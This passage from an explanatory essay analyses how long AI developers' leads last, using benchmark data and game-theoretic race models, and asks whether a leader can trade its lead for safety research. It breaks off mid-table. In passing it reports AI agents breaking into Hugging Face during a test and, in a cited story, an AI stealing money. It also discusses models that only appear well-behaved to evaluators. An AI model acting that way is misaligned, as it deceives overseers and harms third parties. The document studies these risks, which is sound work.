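# Whether and how a leading AI developer spends its lead on safety research

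## What a lead is and what it can be exchanged for

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each tries to build a better one before the others do. Many researchers, including some at these companies, worry that a capable enough AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems behave as their developers intend, even when nobody can check. This research takes time, and competition makes time scarce. A developer well ahead of its rivals could, for a while, slow down or use its staff and computers for safety research without being overtaken.

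Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) mostly tells a story in which companies race, patch the problems they can see, and lose control of their AI systems. Near the end, it describes ways things could go better. In one, a company is "months ahead of all of the competition", meaning the others would need months to catch up. It could put its money, its best people and its own advanced AI systems into safety research, and publish the results for everyone to use.

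His aside about catching up is close to a definition of a lead. The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a follower is a rival behind it. The lead, or lead time, is how long the follower would take, at its present pace, to reach the leader's present capability. If a rival will need until April to match what the leader has in October, the lead is six months. Revenue and user numbers don't affect this measure. If the follower doubles its pace, the lead halves, even if the leader changes nothing.

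A developer spends its lead when it accepts a smaller one in exchange for safety work. Many writers call this "burning" the lead. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there for himself, distinguishes burning a lead from dropping out of the race. A developer that burns its lead slows down without falling behind, and can do so only as long as the lead lasts. One that drops out slows or stops even though rivals will pass it, perhaps because it thinks the risk of continuing is too high. It can still do safety research, with more of its resources than before, but its rivals will then have the most advanced systems.

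Safety research produces knowledge or methods for making AI systems safe. Applying known safeguards to one product is not safety research. For example, if a customer-service chatbot gives some customers offensive replies, its developer might penalise those replies in training until they become rare. This improves the product but does not teach anyone how to make AI systems safe in general. Karnofsky suspects that such training can leave the larger danger in place, because a system that has learned to look well-behaved may pass the same tests as one that is well-behaved. Finding a way to tell them apart would count as safety research.

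Even a known method usually costs something. This cost is the safety tax, or alignment tax. markovial and Dakara, in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, count developers' time, lost performance and extra compute (the processing power that training and running a model takes) as well as money. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, splits the cost differently:

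- A performance tax is the amount by which the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' hours and payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a pretrained model, the raw product of the first stage of training, and a version that is aligned well enough.

Companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept much of any of these, Leike writes. A lead loosens that constraint. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already given two examples in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). In the first, the controls for a powerful AI system take six more months to design and test once everything else works. A developer with a lead of more than six months can finish them and still be ahead. In the second, the safe version runs a hundred times slower than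 the unsafe one. This handicap is harder to compare with a lead, since someone first has to work out how many months of progress it is worth, and it lasts until a better method removes it. Bostrom hoped that the slow version might be only a stopgap.

### Four ways to spend a lead

The bluntest way to spend a lead is to pause capability work, which makes models more capable. OpenAI paused model training in 2026 after its agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the decision, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause only provides time, and whether that time produces any research depends on how the developer uses its engineers and idle chips.

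When Karnofsky's imagined company moves staff and compute to safety research, it produces research directly. Capability work slows as a side effect, because the same people and chips can't do both. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts both halting some kinds of work and shifting effort from risky work to other work as slowing down, but they are very different uses of a developer's lead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). He writes that until the Hugging Face breach, he would have opposed forcing developers to slow down for its own sake and favoured moving resources into alignment. He thinks the move would serve each company's own interest because they all underinvest in alignment so badly. If he is right, a leader may be able to move its first researchers without losing any of its lead.

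A developer can also choose a safer but slower method of building its next model. Karnofsky mentions, among other possibilities, leaving certain kinds of information out of the training data and designing a system to optimize only for short-run results. The developer accepts the safety tax on a particular model in exchange for making that model safer. This produces research as a by-product, to the extent that the developer learns how to do the same thing with a smaller safety tax next time.

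The developer can also finish the model and delay its release. That gives testers more time, perhaps including outsiders if the developer gives them access. The developer loses sales first. Its technical lead need not shrink if it keeps training the next model privately, and it may even use the unreleased model to speed up its own capability work. A delayed release is therefore weak evidence that a developer is spending its lead. Like a pause, a delay produces research only if somebody uses the time for it.

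### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction a of its rival's speed. Measure everyone's position in months of the rival's progress, with the rival starting at zero and the leader at L. After T months the rival stands at T and the leader at L + aT. The two are level when T = L + aT, which gives

T = L / (1 − a).

By then the leader has added aT months' worth of capability. For a lead of six months:

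| Leader's speed, as a share of the rival's | Months until the rival draws level | Leader's progress in that time, in months' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 6 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 24 | 18 |

If progress is proportional to effort, the size of the lead fixes how much effort the leader can move to safety before the rival draws level. A full pause forgoes all capability work for six months. Half speed forgoes half of it for twelve months, which is also six months of work, although the leader has twice as long and makes six months' worth of progress in that time. Every other row of the table also gives six months, because (1 − a)T always equals L. The choice of speed only determines how thinly the leader spreads the safety effort and how capable the models are that researchers can study along the way.

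Progress may well not be proportional to effort. Suppose that a developer can take away half of its capability researchers and chips and still move at 70 per cent of its old speed, because it drops the least promising projects first. The rival then needs 6/0.3 = 20 months to draw level, and half of the leader's resources over 20 months amounts to ten months of full effort. Under that assumption a slow spender gets more safety work out of the same lead than one that stops dead. (The 70 per cent is an illustration. Nobody measured it.)

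The formula also assumes that the rival's pace stays constant. Formal models of races drop this assumption and let each side respond to the other. A rival that sees the leader slow down may well raise more money and work faster. If the rival speeds up to one and a half times its old pace, the lead lasts four months instead of six under a full pause, and six months instead of twelve at half speed. Half speed loses more time because it relies on the rival keeping its old pace for longer.

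Another assumption is that nothing leaks. Karnofsky lists theft among the main threats to a careful developer. If a thief copies the leader's model and gives it to a rival, the leader loses its lead over that rival the same day, whatever the value of a.

Few leaders would want to use up their whole lead. A developer with a six-month lead that wants to keep two months in reserve can use the other four to pause for four months or to work at half speed for eight.

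### What else a leader needs

A lead helps with safety only if the developer is willing to give up some of it and knows how to use the time. A developer can have any two of the lead, the willingness and the knowledge without the third.

Suppose a developer wants to be careful and has a good research plan, but is level with two rivals. Its lead, L, is zero, so the formula gives it no time at any speed below theirs. Bostrom feared this situation. If the controls need six months of extra work and the race is tight, a team that does the work may lose first place to a less careful one. He argued that having more competitors near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The careful team could still do its research, as a dropout in Carlsmith's sense, but it would not be spending a lead.

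Karnofsky's essay illustrates unwillingness to spend a lead on safety with a short dialogue between two people at a leading AI company. One reports that their AI-assisted researchers can build a model ten times the size of the state of the art within weeks. The other fears a disaster. The first replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor getting to market sooner, and that the number of safety incidents is falling anyway. A company run by the first speaker could be a year ahead and would use that year to extend its lead.

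How common that attitude is matters a lot, since developers who race only because they feel forced to should slow down once they have a comfortable lead. Karnofsky came to reject the common view that everyone in AI wants to slow down but feels compelled to race, and he disputed it in an interview with Robert Wiblin after joining Anthropic. If he is right, some developers would not slow down even with a large lead. Governments can also influence the decision. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration, which has mostly resisted binding AI rules, objects that the United States can't pause because China won't.

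A developer with a lead and the will to use it for safety could assign everyone to that work for six months without having a good idea of what to do. Its engineers would probably do what they already know how to do, which is to collect examples of bad behaviour and train the model against them. In Karnofsky's story the companies do this, and incidents become rarer. But the specialists who try to interpret a model's internal workings spend about a week on one case, in which an AI system stole money, and cannot explain how or why it happened. A leader that spent its six months this way would end up level with its rival, with a better-behaved model but no better able to tell whether it was safe.

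No single early text sets out all three conditions. Bostrom's paper covers the need for a lead, and Karnofsky's essay contrasts a company that would use one well with a company that would not. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI strategy, combined the two in the phrase "safety-conscious lead time", in rough notes from 2023 on what an ideal developer would do. He suggested pretending that everything depends on one critical deployment. How well that deployment goes then depends on how much good alignment research has been done by that point and how much safety tax the developer accepts on that model. Safety-conscious lead time and coordination among the leading developers determine how much they can slow down near the end. His scheme includes the third condition in its research term, since months of lead count only if they turn into research of some quality or into safety tax on the model.

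The conditions also interfere with each other. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races to win a lead they can later give up, nobody may end up with much of one. Karnofsky admits that he is asking for a company that is aggressive enough to get in front and careful enough to then give up some of its lead, and that these properties are arguably contradictory. A reader who commented on his essay wrote that every developer can cast itself as the careful one and so justify more capability work today. The reader also asked whether a company that had put capability first for years would recognise when to stop. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory be able to judge when to pause, but that making a pause more likely would take a lot of work beforehand, including on safety standards.

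## Whether any developer has a lead, and how long it lasts

A developer deciding how much of its lead to spend has to know how long the lead is, but nobody can observe that directly. Outsiders estimate it from test scores and release dates. By those estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were too close to rank reliably in autumn 2026, and all three were several months ahead of Chinese developers and of the best models that anyone can download.

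### Turning test scores into months

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the technique, which comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty. The model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty grows. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's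 GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. That rate turns a gap in points into a gap in months:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / points per year.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At 14 points a year, that two-point lead equals about 1.7 months.

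The measurement error is larger than OpenAI's lead of 1.7 months. In Epoch's data of 1 September, the 90 per cent intervals for the top models extend about three points either side of the score. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If Astra and Fable 5.1 each have an error of ±3 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has an error of ±√(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is equivalent to 3.6 months. OpenAI could therefore be more than five months ahead, or Anthropic could be nearly two months ahead.

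The errors probably aren't independent, because both models took many of the same tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that lets Epoch compare two models directly, which may give a narrower error for the difference. Still, the order at the top has changed without any new release. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, by 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in a later edition of Epoch AI's data, and Fable 5 led again by 0.8 in the September edition. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so older models' scores change.

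Comparing release dates avoids the conversion. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes the release date of a follower's model and subtracts the release date of the first leading model that scored at least as high. The result is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. This equals the lead, meaning the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, only if both advance at the same steady pace. For example, if the leader gains 14 points a year and is seven points ahead of a follower that gains seven a year, the leader passed the follower's level six months ago, but the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level.

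Researchers can also compare the length of the tasks that models complete. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. If horizons double every d months, a leader with horizon H₁ is d × log₂(H₁/H₂) months ahead of a follower with horizon H₂. With a doubling time of four months, for instance, a developer at twelve hours is about 2.3 months ahead of one at eight. This method fails once the best models complete nearly everything in the test set, because the testers then have no tasks long enough to tell them apart.

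### The gap between the top developers

By late October 2026, Astra shared first place on the ECI with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 had gained two points since Lee's analysis. Google had caught up quickly since mid-August, when its best model was more than five points, or about 4.6 months, behind Fable 5.

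Other rankings put the same companies close together. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied in September on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index in mid-November. On this evidence, no developer is clearly ahead of its nearest rival.

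OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

In many of those changes, though, a company replaced its own model and so kept its lead. Among the 13 reasoning models that set a record in Epoch's September data, first place passed from one company to another only five times. OpenAI led for three stretches of between 180 and 216 days. Google led twice in between, for 16 days and for 23, and Anthropic took the lead in June 2026.

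A developer can hold first place for six months with a lead shorter than six months. OpenAI stayed in front partly by releasing a new model about when a rival was catching up with the old one. It released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 56 days later. In one edition of Epoch's data, Opus 4.6 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which makes OpenAI's lead at most 56 days. In the September edition, Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower, so Anthropic did not match GPT-5.2 Pro until it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which makes the lead 126 days. The measured lead is a poor basis for deciding how long to pause, because it more than doubled when two scores moved by less than a point.

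### Open-weight and Chinese models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. These models limit how long a leader can stop improving its system without losing its lead, because once an open-weight model matches that system, every rival has one as good.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the closed frontier since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. At the 14 points a year used in the conversion above, 8 points would instead be nearly seven months, and 7 points about six. The lag in months is the time since closed models were at the open model's level, while the lag in points is the distance to the best closed model today. The two agree only if the frontier rose at its average rate in between,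 and it tends to rise in jumps.

The choice of test matters just as much. Estimates for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, vary widely from test to test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability on 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the two cyber results below, and the ECI rows follow from Epoch's September data.

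| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model used for comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, by release date (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| ECI, by release date | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |
| ECI, by points | Claude Fable 5, 10.5 points higher | 9.0 |

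AISI has fewer cyber ranges than separate tasks, so it trusts the range results less. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

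Whether open models are catching up is unclear. AISI put their lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But it warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking for GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, and about 7 months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Both lags are longer than Epoch's general estimate from May, but they come from different tests, so they can't show that the lag grew.

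The best Chinese models overlap heavily with the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was near the short end of that range. It scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had first passed 133 days (4.4 months) earlier with GPT-5.4 Pro. It was also 5.2 points below Fable 5, the leader at the time, and that gap also converts to 4.4 months.

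How much lead a developer can use therefore depends on which rival it worries about. If OpenAI paused for four months, it might lose first place to Anthropic or Google within days, but a Chinese developer would at most have caught up by the end of the pause. If the three American companies could agree to pause together, they would have a few months before a Chinese developer caught up.

### What public scores miss

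All these figures describe models that somebody outside the developer could test. A developer has its models for some time before it releases them. Suppose that the leader holds each model back for h₁ months and the follower for h₂ months. If the leader's true lead is L, the gap between their release dates is

observed lead = L + h₂ − h₁.

A leader that is three months ahead but holds its models for four months before release appears to have no lead over a follower that holds its models for one month.

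Something like this may have happened in early 2025. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. That release ended Google's first spell at the top of the ECI, which had lasted 16 days. OpenAI may have had the stronger model throughout, although the o3 it released may have differed from the one it announced. Similarly, Mythos Preview impressed AISI's testers in April 2026, but Epoch's data lists an early version without a score, and Anthropic's spell in first place began only with Fable 5 in June. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to approved customers in November.

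Secrecy also distorts a developer's view of its own position. It knows its newest internal model but sees only what its rivals have released. Comparing the two makes its lead look longer by however long the rival holds models back. If two developers are exactly level and each holds its models for three months, each will see itself as three months ahead. A careful developer can correct for this, but only by guessing what the other has. (How rivals behave when they can't see each other's progress is a central question in models of AI races.)

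A developer can also lead in one field and trail in another. Lee found that Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the ECI built from mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. If the danger comes from AI systems that do AI research, a lead in software engineering may matter more than one in mathematics, and on that measure OpenAI was behind. Rankings based on human judgements also vary by task. On Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking in mid-November 2026 while Claude Fable 5.2 led for building web pages, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model in the general ranking was 39 points behind, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that users would prefer the leader about 56 per cent of the time. Arena ratings measure what users like, and there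 is no obvious way to convert a gap in them into months.

Finally, developers can train for the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leads it to overestimate some models, and that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. It reduces cherry-picking by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. If followers train for the tests more than leaders do, the true gaps are larger than measured.

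### What shortens a lead

Followers gain on a leader through their own work and by taking or learning things from it. Stealing a model's weights is the quickest way, but the thief needs chips to run the model and may not know how to build the next one, so it could fall behind again when the leader builds its next model. Stolen or leaked training methods take longer to help but can reduce the lead more, because they speed up the follower's own progress. If a follower six months behind starts to progress one and a half times as fast as the leader, it catches up after twelve months and then moves ahead.

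A developer can lose its lead in a method without any theft. When OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, it did not publish how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, and it scored four points higher than o1-preview. By late February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within a point of the full version of o1. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from independent work already under way and how much from seeing that the approach worked. Either way, OpenAI had the new training method to itself for less than half a year.

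Through distillation, a follower can imitate a leader's model without access to the leader's computers. The follower sends a released model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The leader can watch for suspicious accounts and block them, but it has to let customers use the model if it wants to earn money from it. A model kept inside the company can't be copied this way, so delaying a release can protect a technical lead.

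Researchers who change companies take unwritten knowledge with them. In April 2025 Meta's best model was more than 11 ECI points behind the leader. Meta then set up a new laboratory, partly with researchers from rival companies, and the lab's first model, released a year later, was six points behind. At 14 points a year, Meta's lag shrank from about ten months to about five. Meta also spent heavily on computing, so hiring can't explain all of the improvement.

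Matching an older model takes less compute over time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure speculative. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within half a point of GPT-5's score about eight and a half months later, with roughly a seventh of that compute.

### What lengthens a lead

More compute lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments, but it doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that Elon Musk's xAI used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier than GPT-5 and scored about three points lower. These estimates leave out the experiments before the final training run, and a developer that gets better ideas from them may need less compute for that run.

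Security preserves a lead by preventing theft and leaks. It usually slows the leader's own researchers a little, but a leader with poor security may have little lead to preserve. Export controls can also preserve a lead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which should slow Chinese developers. These controls were in force for the whole period covered by Epoch's average gap of seven months, so that figure doesn't indicate whether the gap would have been shorter without them.

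Then there is AI that speeds up AI research. It seems obvious that a leader with better AI would use it to pull further ahead, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that each developer's pace depends only on the capability C of its own best model:

dC/dt = f(C).

If a developer's rate of progress depends only on how capable its own best model is, the follower moves through each level of capability exactly as fast as the leader did. It therefore stays the same number of months behind, however steeply the rate rises with capability. The lead in months grows only if the leader gets more research out of a model than the follower later gets from an equally good one, for example because the leader has more chips to run it on. The lead shrinks if the leader sells access to its best model and the follower uses that model for research.

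A lead that stays the same number of months can still become a much larger difference in capability if progress speeds up. The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, so the last two rows below are hypothetical.

| Pace of the frontier, in points a year | Size of a four-month gap, in points | Past difference of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (before reasoning models) | 2.0 | Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4o |
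| 14 (since September 2024) | 4.7 | o1 to o3 |
| 28 | 9.3 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 |
| 56 | 18.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |

At the fastest of these paces, a follower four months behind would have something like Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the leader had GPT-5. A gap of that size could decide a military or commercial contest, even though the follower would still catch up in four months if the leader stopped.

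The same lead in points amounts to less time as progress accelerates. In July 2023 GPT-4 was 6.7 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2. That was about 13 months of progress at the pace of that period, and would be less than six months at today's pace. If the pace doubles again, a leader that converts its points to months at the old rate will think it has twice as much time as it does.

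## When a leader gains by slowing down

A leader that mainly wants to win or make money will slow down only if it expects to do better that way than by racing, which depends on how its rivals respond. Researchers can use game theory to work out the answer for simplified races in which each competitor pursues its own interests and expects the others to do the same. In the models below, a leader sometimes gains from slowing down, but whether a longer lead makes it more willing to do so varies from model to model.

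### How a lead pays for precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the simplest models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Four things describe their situation:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
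- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information is what the teams know about capabilities: nothing at all, only their own, or everyone's.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

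Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Suppose it goes just below that. It wins, and because its AI system works with probability of about s − Δ, that is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat instead, it expects (1 − e)s. Cutting corners therefore pays when

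s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the follower, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least e.

For example, let the leader's capability be 1.0, the follower's 0.8 and enmity 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning would give the follower about 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 either way and has no reason to lower its safety to win. If the capability gap were 0.4, the leader would choose 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20 per cent. With no gap, the leader would take no precautions.

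The follower takes some precautions too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give its level of precaution as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in the example. The leader's score is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the follower's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The leader's level of precaution is 0.2 higher than the follower's, so it spends its whole lead. Only a leader whose lead is larger than e has any of it left after becoming completely safe.

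One unit of capability in this model is the amount a developer gives up by taking complete precautions. In Bostrom's example, the controls take six extra months, so one unit is six months. A leader three months ahead then has a gap of 0.5, which is enough for complete safety when enmity is 0.5. The leader can spend six months on precautions with only a three-month lead because the follower also spends three months on them. If the follower took no precautions, a leader that wanted to finish first could spend only three months on them.

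Since the leader's safety is Δ/e, halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the gap. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the model to argue that developers should pledge to donate much of any enormous profits from AI. This would reduce enmity by giving the loser less to regret. If both teams in the example pledged half, and considered the donations one-fifth as bad as a disaster, enmity would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader would then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 with the same lead.

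The model's exact probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were too close to rank. The model predicts that developers this close will take almost no precautions, but all three take some. The model is useful for the direction of the effect, which is that the closer the follower is, the fewer precautions a leader can take without risking its lead.

### Why it can be dangerous to know where rivals stand

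Armstrong and colleagues found that a race between AI developers is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
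| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A team that knows neither team's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. But it then wins only if the other team is also weak, and the chance that both are weak shrinks as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks if they are close together. This happens more often than both teams being weak, so the risk falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ rather than the 1/µ² that applies when capabilities are private.

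The fourth row is an exception. When enmity is low and differences in capability are small, public information is safer than private. More competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five.

All of this assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Team 1 wins with probability

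exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k is a team's score and m is what they call decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a team that is 0.2 ahead in score wins about 77 per cent of the time, and as m grows its victory becomes certain. Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees anything. It also changes the effect of information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Close rivals still cut corners in a less decisive race, but they cut fewer, and teams that find themselves far apart can relax.

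They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when nobody knows which approach will work. AI could fit either description. Most new models are better versions of previous ones, but occasionally a new method, like the one behind the first reasoning models, changes how everyone builds them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a historical case in which a lack of information did harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the United States Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode shows that the mechanism is possible, but the researchers picked their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

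*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), removes a different restriction by letting its two states wait. In each period, a state either uses a more or less powerful version of the technology it has, or waits in the hope of understanding it better. Both states keep learning at random intervals, so the follower may catch up. A state that fully understands the technology can use it without risk.

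A leader facing a determined rival isn't necessarily safer three months ahead than one month ahead. A follower that is fairly capable and badly wants to win will gamble while it is behind, because gambling is its only chance, so the race becomes safer if the follower catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

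Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states use the most powerful version available to them whenever the chance that it causes a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Slightly above that, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits, and above about 20 per cent there is one in which the leader waits too. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would make each use safer, but both states would then use the technology instead of waiting.

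### A leader that can slow down and speed up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single decision, but real developers can watch a rival's releases and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote it in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace" the frontier.

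Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. Safety is a threshold, the highest level of capability that current alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1, so a firm that races will eventually pass it. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time. The hazard rises or stays the same as the distance above the threshold grows. A pause doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

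A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races, so they grow at α − β when both race. Firms discount later profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour. They concentrate on two patterns. In the racing pattern both firms always go at full speed. The pacing pattern is more complicated:

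- A follower always races until it catches up.
- The leader takes this as given. It races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, and then pauses while the follower closes the gap. If it is exactly on the threshold, it can instead pace, which means moving at speed g and staying on it.
- Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold to reach them if necessary and then pace together for good. If they are too far above it when they meet, they race.

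The chosen distance may be zero, in which case the leader stops at once, or infinite, in which case it never stops.

Which pattern holds depends on the hazard. Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. Two cutoffs for λ separate the patterns. The numbers in the middle column are for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

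| Effective hazard λ | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing. Firms that are level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing. |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
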